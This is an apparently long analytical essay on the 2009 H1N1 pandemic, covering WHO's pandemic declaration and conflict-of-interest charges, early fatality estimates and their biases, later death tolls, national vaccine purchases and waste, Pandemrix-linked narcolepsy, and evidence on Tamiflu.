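The committee's uneven expertise somewhat weakens this argument. Judging by their posts, Cox, Monto, Wood, Zambon and Tashiro worked most closely on influenza, and of the five only Tashiro had no industry ties to declare. The rest included a diplomat, two aviation doctors and several public health officials, who may well have deferred to the flu specialists. But the committee was judging whether the virus was spreading in communities on more than one continent, which the other members could check against WHO's case reports. Deference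 would have mattered much more if the committee had been judging how dangerous the virus was.

### Whether the declaration triggered the contracts

Cohen and Carter had conceded to *Nature* that many countries ordered vaccine before the declaration that had supposedly triggered the contracts. The BMJ's editor, Fiona Godlee, had gone further in her editorial, writing that the declaration triggered "costly pre-established vaccine contracts around the world".

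Governments were ordering vaccine before WHO declared a pandemic. Pharmaceutical Processing World (2009) carried an Associated Press report of 15 May that GSK already had orders from several countries, to be filled as soon as it received the key ingredient from WHO. About a dozen rich countries, including Canada, France and the United States, had advance deals with vaccine makers. On 22 May the United States, the world's largest buyer, placed an order for $932 million, including $283 million for adjuvant. According to KFF's *U.S. Releases $1B For H1N1 Vaccine Testing, Production*, Chan was defending her decision to hold off on Phase 6, the pandemic declaration, that same day.

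But more orders followed the declaration. Pharmaceutical Commerce's *Swine Flu (H1N1) Pandemic Spreads Huge Vaccine Orders* (2009) reported in July that the United States had committed another $884 million and that European governments had made similar commitments. By these figures, the United States committed a little over half of its money before the declaration. Officials made the July purchases under existing contracts, but they still had to decide to spend the money, and nothing in the report suggests that Phase 6 obliged them to.

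The Review Committee nonetheless accepted that Phase 6 would trigger some manufacturers' advance purchase agreements. It didn't name a country with such an agreement, and neither did Cohen and Carter. A government that bought some vaccine in May could still have held a contract for more that depended on Phase 6.

A chapter of *The Public Health Response to 2009 H1N1* describes the agreements as requiring some manufacturers to switch to making pandemic vaccine. Such a clause obliges the company to supply, which protects a government from having to wait behind other buyers. A clause that obliges the government to buy is a much better reason to suspect the seller. Critics called both kinds of clause a "trigger", and the secrecy of the contracts made it hard to tell them apart.

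Phase 6 could also prompt spending where no contract clause required it. WHO had reviewed 119 national pandemic plans and found that 68 per cent followed WHO's phases, while only about half set out the country's own triggers for action. A ministry with no trigger of its own was likely to use WHO's. The Review Committee heard that some countries with no cases had started their response when WHO raised the phase. Others did not wait for WHO, including Britain, which had activated its plan by 27 April, when its first cases were confirmed and two days before WHO declared Phase 5.

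The Emergency Committee's terms of reference did not include advising on whether companies should make a vaccine, and the manufacturers and their main customers decided when to switch from seasonal to pandemic production. An adviser who wanted to enrich a vaccine maker could at most have hastened the declaration, which would have benefited only firms whose contracts were tied to it. WHO waited six weeks at Phase 5 before declaring a pandemic. The BMJ's theory depends on a contract with a Phase 6 clause, a company that stood to gain from it and an adviser who pushed WHO on that company's behalf, and the journalists documented none of these.

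### What a search for influence could find

The Review Committee reported in 2011 that it had interviewed staff, advisers and industry representatives, reviewed documents, and found "no evidence of attempted or actual influence by commercial interests" on WHO's advice or decisions.

The weight of this finding depends on whom the committee interviewed. Its report thanks interviewees by name, including three who had served on the Emergency Committee: Mackenzie, Thibeault and Anthony Evans. None of the three had declared ties to a drug company. The list omits the five experts who had, as well as Hayden, Nicholson and Osterhaus. The reviewers may have spoken to some of them in private, and executives from GSK, Novartis, Roche and Sanofi Pasteur did appear before the committee. But the people best placed to say whether a company had pressured them do not seem to have answered that question in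 public.

It is also unclear how far back the committee's search went. The committee mentioned the 2004 guidelines as background to WHO's antiviral policy, and it faulted WHO for not disclosing in time the interests of experts who had advised on its plans. It did not discuss Hayden's annex or his fees in that account. Its finding is persuasive about the 2009 decisions, because the committee read the internal files on them, but it shouldn't be taken as clearing the earlier guidance.

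Confidential documents that tobacco companies had to disclose in 1999 alerted WHO to possible interference in its work against smoking. Gro Harlem Brundtland, then Director-General, set up an independent inquiry, which found that the industry had funded an elaborate campaign to undermine WHO. Godlee cited the inquiry as an example for Chan to follow. It had the companies' own papers to work from, whereas Cohen and Carter saw some of Roche's marketing material but no company records about the Emergency Committee. A company's files would be far more likely than WHO's to contain evidence of a covert approach to an adviser.

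WHO was in frequent contact with the manufacturers. Chan held a teleconference with them on 29 April 2009, the day WHO moved to Phase 5. On 19 May she and the UN Secretary-General met the chief executives of all known flu vaccine makers, and weekly calls followed. The recorded purpose of these contacts was to press the companies to donate vaccine to poor countries and set aside a tenth of their production for UN agencies to buy. A suspicious reader could also see them as opportunities for the companies to press WHO. GSK and Sanofi Pasteur pledged 150 million doses between them. Many other firms had little to offer because they had already promised their output to rich countries.

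The companies' vaccine donations were also slower than their representative, Luc Hessel, suggested. He told the Strasbourg hearing in January 2010 that they had given 160 million doses to developing countries. According to the Review Committee, donated vaccine became available only in late February, and WHO delivered 78 million doses in all.

Godlee wrote that the investigation had found WHO's key decisions to be "far from" free of commercial influence. Cohen and Carter had found undisclosed ties, and WHO would not answer questions about them. This justified the demand for disclosure, but it wasn't evidence that the ties had influenced a decision. Cohen and Carter's suspicion would have been much easier to test if WHO had published the interests in 2009, when reporters first asked for them.

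### Disclosure or exclusion

Chan wrote in June 2010 that WHO was already tightening its rules for dealing with industry. The Review Committee noted in 2011 that WHO was improving how it managed conflicts of interest during the review. Two days after the list came out, PACE (2010) quoted Flynn as saying that the 15 experts had "regrettably" got it wrong. He told the Bureau that WHO should name such experts when it appoints them. WHO's vaccine group already worked in much this way, so there was no practical obstacle.

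Others thought disclosure was not enough. Barbara Mintzes, who studies drug promotion at the University of British Columbia, said that nobody with links to a company should sit on a committee that writes guidelines about its products. She said WHO could still consult such people, but with a "firewall" that kept them out of the decision. Godlee wanted the same rule for all major decisions on public health. Nicholson replied that companies and the experts who work with them hold some of the most relevant information, and that shutting them out could leave WHO without it.

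Steven Novella, a Yale neurologist who edits the website Science-Based Medicine, took a middle view that June. He distinguished bribes, shares and large payments from a grey area of lecture fees and research contracts, where the expert's income does not depend on the advice. He placed all of WHO's flu advisers in the grey area and thought critics had become too quick to treat any industry tie as corruption. But he found Chan's reasons for secrecy unconvincing and wrote that "there is no downside to full disclosure".

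Novella's scale fits the Emergency Committee better than it fits Hayden. A few thousand dollars from several competing firms gives an adviser little reason to call a pandemic. Hayden, however, was writing about a product while its maker paid him. Mintzes's rule would have done WHO very little harm in his case, because WHO could have heard his evidence and asked someone else to write the annex. The same rule would have removed four of the Emergency Committee's five closest specialists in influenza, so publishing their interests on the day they were appointed would have been the better remedy.

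WHO has kept the 2009 committee's declarations of interests online but has since revised the page. Zambon's entry now gives her post at the UK Health Security Agency, which did not exist during the pandemic. Governments can still tie vaccine contracts to a WHO announcement. *The devil's in the detail*, a 2025 appraisal of ways to finance pandemic preparedness, gives WHO's declaration of an international health emergency as an example of an event on which an advance purchase contract may depend. In 2009 that declaration came on 25 April, at the Emergency Committee's first meeting and almost seven weeks before Phase 6. A contract tied to that declaration would therefore take effect earlier than one tied to Phase 6, leaving the experts less time to learn about the virus and the public less time to find out who the experts were.

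## How dangerous the virus was and what could be known in mid-2009

Governments that ordered vaccine in May 2009 had to guess how many people the virus would kill. The toll depends on how many people catch a virus and on its infection fatality rate, or deaths divided by all infections, including those no doctor sees. Early in an epidemic, nobody can count the infections. Researchers instead use a case fatality ratio, which divides deaths by the cases they know of or can estimate. If they miss most of the mild cases, the ratio will be far too high.

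The first published estimate of the case fatality rate, from Mexico in May, was 0.4 per cent. At the end of November an American official put the rate for the United States at 0.018 per cent, less than a twentieth of that. Part of the drop reflects a real difference between the two countries, but much of it came from better estimates of the number of mild cases.

### The first estimates

In mid-May, about four weeks before WHO declared the pandemic, Fraser, Donnelly and colleagues (2009) estimated in *Pandemic potential of a strain of influenza A (H1N1)* that 23,000 people in Mexico had caught the virus by late April. Infection Control Today's *Swine flu early findings about pandemic potential reported* puts the deaths at 91, a fatality ratio of 0.4 per cent. The number of infections could have been from 6,000 to 32,000, so the researchers put the ratio between 0.3 and 1.8 per cent.

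NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, called the virus considerably less lethal than that of 1918 but somewhat more lethal than the usual seasonal viruses. Even so, a virus that infected a quarter of Americans and killed 0.4 per cent of those infected would have caused about 300,000 deaths.

*Use of Cumulative Incidence of Novel Influenza A/H1N1 in Foreign Travelers* estimated the number of infections in Mexico from how often visitors caught the virus there, assuming that Mexicans caught it at least as often. It estimated 113,000 to 375,000 cases in April alone, roughly a hundred times or more the 1,204 that Mexico had confirmed by 8 May. The researchers thought even this was probably too low, because visitors mix less with local people than local people do with each other.

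Dividing the same 91 deaths by the case totals estimated from travellers gives a ratio between 0.02 and 0.08 per cent. This estimate is crude because some people who fell ill in April died in May and some deaths went unrecorded. Even so, careful researchers studying the same outbreak could have arrived at 1.8 per cent or 0.02 per cent, depending on how they counted the sick.

Too few people had died outside Mexico to establish how deadly the virus was. By 15 June, four days after the declaration, countries had reported 163 deaths, including 108 in Mexico and 45 in the United States, according to *Mitigation Approaches to Combat the Flu Pandemic*. About two-thirds of the evidence on deaths therefore came from Mexico, where doctors had mostly identified the severely ill.

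In July, during Argentina's winter, the country's confirmed cases rose from 2,409 to 5,712 and its confirmed deaths from 55 to 337, raising the share of confirmed cases that had died from 2.2 to 5.9 per cent. *An Analysis of 332 Fatalities Infected with Pandemic 2009 Influenza A (H1N1)* reports that people attributed the high early mortality to the way Argentina was counting cases, but worried that the disease might be taking a different course there. An official looking at Argentina that month could reasonably have been unsure that the virus was mild.

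### Why the estimates varied so much

On 14 July Garske, Legrand and colleagues (2009), in *Assessing the severity of the novel influenza A/H1N1 pandemic*, described two errors that bias early estimates in opposite directions. Doctors test the sickest patients and miss mild cases, which makes a virus look deadlier than it is. This bias can grow as an epidemic spreads, because laboratories can't keep up and test only the worst cases. The второй error comes from the delay between falling ill and dying. While cases are rising fast, many patients already counted will die later, so dividing deaths so far by cases so far makes the virus look milder than it is. During the SARS epidemic this ratio rose as the delayed deaths were counted, and some people feared that the virus was becoming more virulent.

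So officials could not assume that the first figures were too high, although in 2009 the error that inflated them turned out to be much the larger one. Garske and colleagues counted 429 deaths in nearly 100,000 reported cases, a ratio of about 0.5 per cent, but wrote that the true ratio could be considerably lower and comparable to that of seasonal flu. They still expected more deaths than in an ordinary season, because far more people lacked immunity. Neil Ferguson, an author of both this paper and the Mexican estimate, understood the problem and advised WHO's Emergency Committee.

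Estimates of how deadly the virus was depend heavily on how many cases went uncounted. *Risk factors associated with mortality in patients infected with influenza A/H1N1* cites a study of six Mexican hospitals between March and June, in which 58 of 899 patients became critically ill. Of those 58, 41 per cent died, or about 24 people. If no other patients died, the death rate among the 899 was 2.7 per cent.

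Multiplying 2.7 per cent by the share of infected people who end up in hospital gives an infection fatality rate, but nobody knew that share in June 2009. The table applies three possible values to the United States, assuming that a quarter of its 307 million people, about 77 million, catch the virus.

| Share of infections that reach hospital | Infection fatality rate | American deaths |
|---|---|---|
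| 10 per cent | 0.27 per cent | About 205,000 |
| 1 per cent | 0.027 per cent | About 20,000 |
| 0.4 per cent | 0.011 per cent | About 8,000 |

All three rows use the same patients and deaths. The death toll in the top row is catastrophic, while the tolls in the bottom two are below the 36,000 or so deaths of an average American flu season.

The third value comes from Reed, Angulo and colleagues (2009), who calculated in *Estimates of the Prevalence of Pandemic (H1N1) 2009, United States, April–July 2009* that the 43,677 confirmed American cases represented between 1.8 million and 5.7 million actual cases, with 9,000 to 21,000 people in hospital. The midpoints of those ranges put about 0.4 per cent of cases in hospital. But they published the estimate in December, and an official relying only on confirmed cases that summer would have seen a much higher share in hospital.

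The 2.7 per cent hospital death rate is no more certain. *Impact of antiviral treatment and hospital admission delay on risk of death* used a larger Mexican surveillance system and found that 14 per cent of hospital patients who tested positive had died. Using that rate in the table would multiply every death toll by five. The researchers thought their figures were probably too high, because the system picked up few mild cases. Multiplying a Mexican hospital death rate by an American admission rate is also unreliable, because the two countries don't admit the same kinds of patients.

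Garske and colleagues proposed estimating the share of patients who died in two steps, both measured in one country. Health authorities would closely follow the first thousand or so cases to learn what share went to hospital, then follow hospital patients to learn what share died, and multiply the two. This method needs fewer cases than dividing deaths by cases. The researchers calculated that simple division would require full records of 3,200 cases to estimate the ratio to within about 50 per cent of its true value if the virus killed 0.5 per cent of patients, and 8,000 if it killed 0.2 per cent. Either sample would contain about 16 deaths. If the virus killed 0.02 per cent, it would take 80,000 cases to reach 16 deaths, more than even a well-run health service could have followed by June.

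The method can still go badly wrong, as it did in the Indian city of Pune. In *Pandemic Influenza (H1N1) 2009 Is Associated with Severe Disease in India* (2010), Mishra, Chadha and colleagues used it on patients from August to October 2009. They found that 8.6 per cent of cases went to hospital and 10 per cent of those patients died, and multiplied the two to estimate that 0.86 per cent of cases died. They concluded that the pandemic was worse than those of 1957 and 1968.

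Their figures can't be right as an infection fatality rate. If 8.6 per cent of cases went to hospital, the city's 569 hospital patients came from only about 6,600 cases, or roughly one person in 600 in an urban area of 4 million. The virus was new and was among the main flu strains there for three months, so far more people must have caught it and stayed at home.

In the same hospitals, by the same method, seasonal influenza killed 0.13 per cent of detected cases, so the new virus looked more than six times as deadly. Missing the mild cases inflates both rates but should distort the ratio between them much less. There were only eight seasonal flu deaths, too few to make the ratio reliable, but the result is a reminder that a virus that looks ordinary in Boston can look frightening in Pune. *Lessons from a one-year hospital-based surveillance of acute respiratory infections in Berlin* (Nachtnebel,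 Greutelaers and colleagues, 2012) cites national estimates of the fatality rate from 0.005 per cent in New Zealand to 1.7 per cent in Peru, a 340-fold difference.

### The autumn forecasts

On 24 August 2009 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of leading American scientists, published a scenario for the coming autumn and winter in which 30 to 50 per cent of Americans caught the virus, as many as 1.8 million went to hospital and 30,000 to 90,000 died (Kerley, Owens and Bass, 2009, *Up to Half of U.S. Population Could Get Swine Flu*). PCAST's *Report to the President on U.S. Preparations for 2009-H1N1 Influenza* gives 30,000 to 40,000 deaths for a normal flu season. The council called its figures "a plausible scenario, not a prediction", according to Deccan Herald's *H1N1 could kill 90,000 in US, says report*.

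About 12,000 Americans died in the pandemic's first year, well below the range in the PCAST scenario. *Community Mitigation Guidelines to Prevent Pandemic Influenza* (Qualls, Levitt and colleagues, 2017) gives that figure and an estimate of 43 million to 89 million infections, which together imply an infection fatality rate of 0.013 to 0.028 per cent. The PCAST scenario implies 0.03 to 0.06 per cent. The advisers therefore overestimated the number of infections about twofold and the deadliness of the virus two- to threefold. Neither error was large by the standards of that summer, but they multiplied in the projected death toll.

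The range was also too narrow given what was known. In December, *The Severity of Pandemic H1N1 Influenza in the United States* (Presanis, De Angelis and colleagues, 2009) gave two estimates of the share of people with symptoms who died, using data from the spring wave in Milwaukee and New York. The estimate based on the number of patients who saw a doctor was 0.048 per cent, and the one based on a telephone survey of New Yorkers was 0.007 per cent. The second was probably too low, because many things besides influenza cause a fever and a cough, so the survey probably counted too many cases. The researchers thought the truth lay between the two.

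With their margins of error, the two estimates of the fatality rate range from 0.005 to 0.096 per cent, according to CIDRAP News' *Researchers estimate relatively low H1N1 fatality rate* (2009). If 60 million Americans had fallen ill, between 3,000 and 58,000 would have died. PCAST's lowest figure was the death toll of an ordinary flu season, so its scenario left out lower tolls, including the actual one.

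This is defensible, because hospitals need to plan for a bad winter and a scenario written for them should lean towards the bad end. But newspapers led with the 90,000, and most readers don't distinguish between what is plausible and what is likely. The CDC's director, Thomas Frieden, did say at the time that the winter could be much milder, according to ISHN's *Swine flu could hospitalize nearly two million Americans this winter*. ISHN also quoted Marc Lipsitch, who had helped to prepare the report, as saying the figures were a possibility. Lipsitch was the senior author of the December study with the much lower range. He seems, rightly, to have changed his estimate when he had better data.

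On 2 September, an opinion piece in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Flu forecast is based on suspect data* (2009), called the scenario's three main assumptions "highly suspect". The writer was right that the toll would not be so dire. But the first assumption he attacked, that infections would rise steeply from September, well ahead of the usual winter season, proved correct. On 12 November the CDC estimated that the United States had already had 22 million cases and 3,900 deaths.

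The British worst case was 65,000 deaths in a country of about 62 million, about three and a half times the death rate implied by PCAST's 90,000. The figure looks more like a planning assumption than the health department's expectation, which is what Flynn took it for. PCAST's members described their own scenario as a "reasonable worst case" planning assumption, and the British number fits that description.

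If a quarter of Britons had caught the virus, it would have had to kill about 0.4 per cent of them to cause 65,000 deaths, which matches the first Mexican estimate. The figure was a reasonable worst case in June, since a published study supported it. Each month of British data made it harder to justify, and Flynn had a point when he complained about it.

### The later death tolls

Critics in 2010 compared these forecasts with WHO's count of 18,449 laboratory-confirmed deaths, which was bound to be too low. The virus may no longer be detectable by the time a patient dies (CDC, 2012), and many people die of a bacterial infection or heart attack triggered by influenza. Two teams later estimated the full toll.

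| Estimate | Period | Deaths counted | Number | Share under 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO's count | April 2009 to August 2010 | Laboratory-confirmed | 18,449 | About 85 per cent, in seven countries |
| Dawood and colleagues | First 12 months in each country | Respiratory and cardiovascular | 284,400 (151,700 to 575,400) | 80 per cent |
| Simonsen and colleagues | April to December 2009 | Respiratory | 123,000 to 203,000 | 62 to 85 per cent |
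| Simonsen and colleagues, ordinary season before 2009 | One season | Respiratory | 210,000 (148,000 to 249,000) | 19 per cent |

Dawood, Iuliano and colleagues (2012), in *Estimated global mortality associated with the first 12 months of 2009 pandemic*, estimated the death toll by multiplying the share of people who fell ill in 12 countries by the share of patients who died in five rich ones. Poor countries have higher death rates from chest infections, so the researchers scaled the result up by a multiplier based on those rates, then added deaths from heart disease and strokes. The range in the table covers only the middle half of their estimates. For respiratory deaths alone, the 5th to 95th percentiles ran from 39,000 to 1.3 million.

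Simonsen, Spreeuwenberg and colleagues (2013), in *Global Mortality Estimates for the 2009 Influenza Pandemic from the GLaMOR Project*, started from death records instead. In 20 countries they looked for the rise in respiratory deaths that followed the rise in positive flu tests. They then estimated deaths in the rest of the world with a statistical model based on features such as population age, income and the number of doctors. WHO funded the work and had an interest in a high toll, but the central estimates of respiratory deaths were a little below Dawood's.

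The second method is better where records exist, because it measures deaths that actually occurred. Its total is probably too low, since the team counted only respiratory deaths and stopped at the end of 2009. In Mexico and Argentina, where the team could measure both, deaths from all causes were about double the respiratory ones. They wrote that if this held everywhere, the true figure would be 300,000 to 400,000. But these were two of the hardest-hit countries, so they are a weak basis for estimating deaths elsewhere.

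The teams disagree about where people died. Dawood and colleagues placed 51 per cent of the deaths in Africa and South-East Asia, while Simonsen and colleagues found the highest death rates in the Americas. Neither team had much data from the poorest countries, so it is still unclear how the virus behaved there, which worried WHO throughout 2009.

By Simonsen's figures, respiratory disease from the virus killed about 5 people in every 100,000 in Mexico and Argentina, and about 0.3 in Spain, France and Germany. This difference explains much of the argument in Strasbourg, because the first alarming reports came from one of the worst-hit countries in the world, while the politicians who called the alarm needless came from a region the virus had largely spared. Mexico's outbreak looked severe partly because its doctors missed mild cases, but by these figures it was also much worse than the outbreaks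 in those European countries.

### Deaths and years of life lost

By number of deaths, 2009 looks like an ordinary or slightly light flu year, but the people who died were younger than usual. The CDC later estimated that 87 per cent of the Americans killed by the pandemic were under 65, whereas in a normal season about 90 per cent are older than that. More than twice as many children died as in a usual season, according to Qualls and colleagues.

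Viboud, Miller and colleagues (2010), in *Preliminary Estimates of Mortality and Years of Life Lost*, added up the years that the people who died could have expected to live. They put the average age at death at 37 in the pandemic, against 76 for seasonal flu. By their figures, each person who died in the pandemic lost about 45 years of life, whereas a 76-year-old has perhaps ten left. At those rates, 12,000 pandemic deaths come to about 540,000 years of life lost, 50% more than the roughly 360,000 lost in 36,000 seasonal flu deaths.

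The estimated years of life lost in the United States range from 334,000, comparable to a bad seasonal flu year, to the 1.97 million that WHO's defenders could cite. The higher figure is doubtful. It rests on 44,100 deaths from all causes, and the researchers assumed that the people who died were as young as the patients with laboratory-confirmed influenza. People whose heart or lungs fail after flu are usually older, and doctors may have been quicker to test young patients.

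Another objection to counting years of life lost is that it overstates the harm to people who were already ill, since a 40-year-old with heart disease has a shorter life expectancy than a healthy one. About 80 per cent of adults hospitalised because of the virus already had another illness. But the measure overstates the harm to elderly people who die of seasonal flu for the same reason, so the objection weakens the comparison less than it otherwise would.

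Simonsen's table avoids most of these difficulties because it applies one method to both kinds of year. It gives about 117,000 respiratory deaths among people under 65 in 2009, against about 40,000 in an ordinary season. The pandemic was therefore roughly three times as deadly as normal flu for people under 65, but milder for older people. Dawood and colleagues reached a similar result by counting years of life lost. They estimated 9.7 million, 3.4 times as many as the same number of deaths would have caused with the usual age pattern, according to CIDRAP News' *CDC estimate of global H1N1 pandemic deaths* (2012).

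Viboud and colleagues concluded that "mild", "moderate" and "severe" are poor words for a pandemic, because each describes only the total number of deaths.

### When the evidence supported "mild"

In June 2009 the evidence did not support calling the virus mild worldwide. The only well-known fatality estimate suggested a severity similar to that of the 1957 pandemic, and most of the deaths were in Mexico. In July Garske and colleagues thought the virus might be no deadlier per case than seasonal flu, but Argentina's figures were still rising.

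By the end of August there was good evidence that the virus was mild in rich countries. New Zealand had gone through most of its winter with few deaths. CIDRAP News' *CDC offers perspective on White House flu severity scenario* (2009) reported that American health officials were already describing severity as mild to moderate and in line with seasonal flu. There was still a fear that the virus would become more severe in the northern autumn, as the 1918 virus had. That fear had mostly faded by early December, when the CDC had data on 22 million cases and the fatality ratio was still about 0.018 per cent.

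New York health officials could have known part of this sooner. *Case Fatality Rates Based on Population Estimates of Influenza-Like Illness* (Hadler, Konty and colleagues, 2010) describes how the city's health department telephoned about 1,000 households in late May and another 1,000 in mid-June to ask who had been ill. The lower of the two December estimates is based on these surveys. Similar low-cost surveys in a dozen cities would not have settled how dangerous the virus was by 11 June, but they would have helped more than another month of counting confirmed cases.

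WHO updated its published facts as this evidence came in, but kept its overall assessment at "moderate" and Phase 6. That was defensible until about December. After that, the gap between the facts and the assessment is hard to excuse, at least with respect to rich countries, because WHO had data from two waves and no sign that the virus had changed.

The low toll doesn't by itself show that either the declaration or the forecasts were foolish. The forecasters offered a "plausible scenario" and a "reasonable worst case" without giving odds, and nobody can check a plausible scenario against the outcome.

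Still, the Mexican estimate, the British worst case and the American scenario were all too high. This alone is weak evidence of bias, because the first may have influenced the other two, but there is also a known cause of bias, which is that the severely ill get counted first. Garske and colleagues had published this explanation in July, so a forecaster in August could have allowed for it.

Simonsen and colleagues judged that the vaccine arrived too late to affect deaths in 2009, so forecasters cannot credit it with averting the deaths they predicted. Hospitals may have made more difference. Presanis and colleagues thought that the death rate could be four or five times higher among people without access to intensive care. A virus that killed one in 5,000 patients in New York might have killed one in 1,000 in a city with no ventilators, and WHO had to warn both kinds of city.

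## What the response cost and whether it was proportionate

Governments paid for far more vaccine than people were willing to take. France, Britain, Germany and the United States have the best records of what they bought and threw away. Britain's official reviewers called the response proportionate, while French state auditors saw a "major disproportion" between the money spent and the result.

### Vaccine bought, used and burned

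| Country | Doses ordered | Doses finally bought | Doses nobody used at home | Public cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 94 million | 44 million | About 20 million burned, 12 million given to WHO | €685 million to €756 million |
| United Kingdom | 90 million from GSK | Just under 35 million from GSK | More than 20 million | £587 million, besides £655 million on preparedness |
| Germany | 50 million | 34 million | 28.7 million | €239 million to the states for unused doses |
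| United States | 229 million, by a trade press count | 190 million | About 70 million | $4.17 billion by December 2010 |

The costs are not strictly comparable, because each country counted different things.

The French figures are the most detailed. In *Rapport d'information*, Milon (2011) presented the French Senate with a study by the Cour des comptes, the state auditors. The government cancelled orders for 50 million of its 94 million doses in January 2010 and paid the manufacturers €48.5 million in compensation. Of the 44 million doses it kept, vaccinators used 5.9 million on just under 5.4 million people, about one in twelve of the population. More than 2 million doses sent to vaccination centres disappeared from the records. The state had burned about 10 million doses by December 2010 and burned another 9.8 million in 2011, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *L'ÉPRUS détruit ses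 derniers stocks*.

The auditors put the cost of the campaign at more than €110 per person vaccinated, excluding the antivirals and masks that France already held. In January 2009, France's stock of pandemic supplies was worth €592 million.

Britain's figures come from *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (July 2010), a review the government commissioned from Deirdre Hine, a former chief medical officer for Wales. Under contracts signed in 2007, which WHO's declaration activated, Britain could buy up to 132 million doses of vaccine. It ordered 90 million doses of GSK's vaccine, Pandemrix, then negotiated the delivery down to just under 35 million. The Independent's *Swine flu outbreak cost UK £1.2bn* reported that more than 20 million doses were left over. On 29 April 2009, when the country had five confirmed cases, the prime minister announced that Britain would raise its antiviral stockpile from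 33.5 million to 50 million treatments, enough for 80 per cent of the population.

Germany cut its order from 50 million to 34 million doses, largely because one dose per person turned out to be enough, according to Scrip's *Germany and Spain change swine flu vaccine orders*. GSK waived the other 16 million as a gesture of goodwill, arznei-telegramm's *A quarter billion euros worth of swine flu vaccines to be trashed* reports. Health insurers paid only for the doses doctors used, so the states had to pay for the other 28.7 million, according to the Belgian broadcaster BRF. In August 2011 officials were looking for a firm to burn as many as 16 million vials, according to DW's *Surplus to requirements* (2011). Well over a year earlier, after Germany switched to a single dose in December 2009, a Bundestag paper had estimated that more than 20 million doses would go unused even if a third of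 Germans were vaccinated.

The United States had more than $6 billion available for its response, according to *Influenza Pandemic* (2011), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. CIDRAP's summary, *GAO details spending on, lessons from 2009 pandemic*, reports that the health department had spent $4.17 billion of it by December 2010, including $1.72 billion on vaccine and supplies. Americans had received 91 million doses by the spring of 2010, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *CDC to release action plan for dealing with unused or expired*. That is nearly half of the 190 million bought, a much higher share than in France or Germany. Even so, Live Science's *Swine Flu* put the value of expired and expiring doses at nearly half a billion dollars.

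Two things besides fear explain much of the vaccine surplus. In May 2009 scientists expected each person to need two doses, and trials did not show that one was enough until October. Then few people came to be vaccinated. Even a government that had judged the danger of the virus correctly could have ordered twice as much vaccine as it needed.

Governments' next decisions are harder to excuse. The European Medicines Agency formally approved vaccination with a single dose on 20 November, and the French auditors thought this had been highly likely for more than a month. France waited until January to stop deliveries. Its health ministry said it wanted to be ready for another wave and to have enough vaccine in single-dose vials. The auditors replied that France could have cancelled 65 million doses, 15 million more than it did, and still kept a comfortable reserve. At the average price and rate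 of compensation, cancelling the extra doses would have saved about €100 million.

### What the vaccine achieved

Britain had hoped for its first doses in August 2009 and began vaccinating on 21 October. By 8 January 2010 its vaccine advisers had evidence that the virus had fallen to a low level, and they advised against extending the programme to more healthy people. France had vaccinated about a million people by the end of November, a few weeks before its epidemic peaked.

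In the United States, where far more people took the vaccine, Borse and colleagues at the CDC later estimated that it had prevented between 200 and 500 deaths. About 12,000 Americans died, so the vaccine reduced deaths by roughly 2 to 4 per cent. The $1.72 billion spent on vaccine and supplies works out to between $3.4 million and $8.6 million for each death prevented. American agencies at the time valued a life saved at roughly $6 million to $9 million when judging regulations, so the purchase may have come close to being worth the money even in a mild pandemic. It looks worse if the $1.49 billion that went to state and local authorities is included, though some of that money paid for things other than vaccination.

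The British figures are less favourable. Officials there valued a life saved at £1.6 million, so the £587 million response needed to prevent about 370 deaths to cover its cost through lives saved alone. Britain recorded 457 deaths, so that would have meant preventing nearly half the deaths that would otherwise have occurred, which seems unlikely with a vaccine that arrived in late October. Hine also counted illness and hospital stays, but accepted that nobody can know how much the measures achieved.

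Straight Statistics' *Flu deaths*, published soon after Hine's report, said most people would consider 457 deaths very mild compared with the 12,000 a year that the health department attributes to seasonal flu. The pandemic was mild in Britain, but this comparison makes it look milder than it was, because it has the same fault as Wodarg's comparison of Flensburg with Mexico.

The 77 countries that shared WHO's 78 million donated doses got their vaccine later still. France gave its last batches after WHO asked for more in June and August 2010, and WHO declared the pandemic over that August. Donation reduced waste in rich countries, but it can't have reduced deaths by much in many of the recipient countries.

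### Pandemrix and narcolepsy

In August 2010 doctors in Finland and Sweden reported that children and teenagers were developing narcolepsy after receiving Pandemrix. Narcolepsy is a lifelong condition that makes people fall asleep uncontrollably during the day, and many also suddenly lose muscle control when they laugh or are surprised. Both countries had used only Pandemrix, which contains an adjuvant called AS03.

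In July 2011 the European Medicines Agency advised against giving the swine flu vaccine Pandemrix to people under 20 in most circumstances. Studies in Finland and Sweden had found that vaccinated children and adolescents were six to thirteen times as likely to develop narcolepsy, an increase of about three to seven cases for every 100,000 vaccinated. English researchers later estimated one case for every 55,000 or so children vaccinated, or a little under two per 100,000. By one estimate, about 700 children across Europe were affected. In 2015 a British boy received £120,000 under the government's vaccine damage scheme.

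The cause of the narcolepsy is unsettled. Nearly all the patients carry a common variant of an immune gene, and most researchers think the immune system destroys the brain cells that keep people awake. Some suspect that a protein in the virus resembles one in those cells. That would explain why doctors in China saw more narcolepsy after the 2009–10 winter, although few of their patients had been vaccinated. The adjuvant alone is a poor explanation, because a very similar GSK vaccine made in Canada with the same adjuvant produced far fewer cases. It may still have strengthened a reaction that something else started.

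Wodarg warned in January 2010 that adjuvants might provoke autoimmune disease. He deserves some credit for that, though he had no evidence about this vaccine. In July 2010, a month before the first reports of narcolepsy, Hine noted a suggestion that "unfounded concerns" about safety had put people off vaccination.

Officials could not have found the risk in trials before the vaccine went out. If a side effect strikes one child in 16,000, roughly the Finnish rate, a trial would need about 48,000 vaccinated children to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. Vaccinating quickly therefore carried a risk that nobody could have specified in 2009. The possibility of such side effects is also a reason to vaccinate healthy children more cautiously once a disease looks mild, because the benefit is then smaller but the risk of an unknown side effect is not.

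### Whether the antivirals worked

Governments had stockpiled oseltamivir (Tamiflu), believing that it kept people out of hospital. Jefferson and his Cochrane colleagues spent years trying to get the full trial reports from Roche, and in 2014 they published a review based on them. Oseltamivir shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. The reviewers found no reliable evidence that it reduced hospital admissions or serious complications, and they found that it caused nausea and vomiting.

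Two replies came from researchers who thought the drug was more effective. Muthuri and colleagues analysed records of more than 29,000 patients admitted to hospital with the 2009 virus and found that the odds of dying were about a fifth lower among those who had received drugs of this type. Roche paid for the study. Because it was not a trial, the treated patients may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not measure. Patients also had to survive long enough to be treated, which could make the drugs look more effective than they were.

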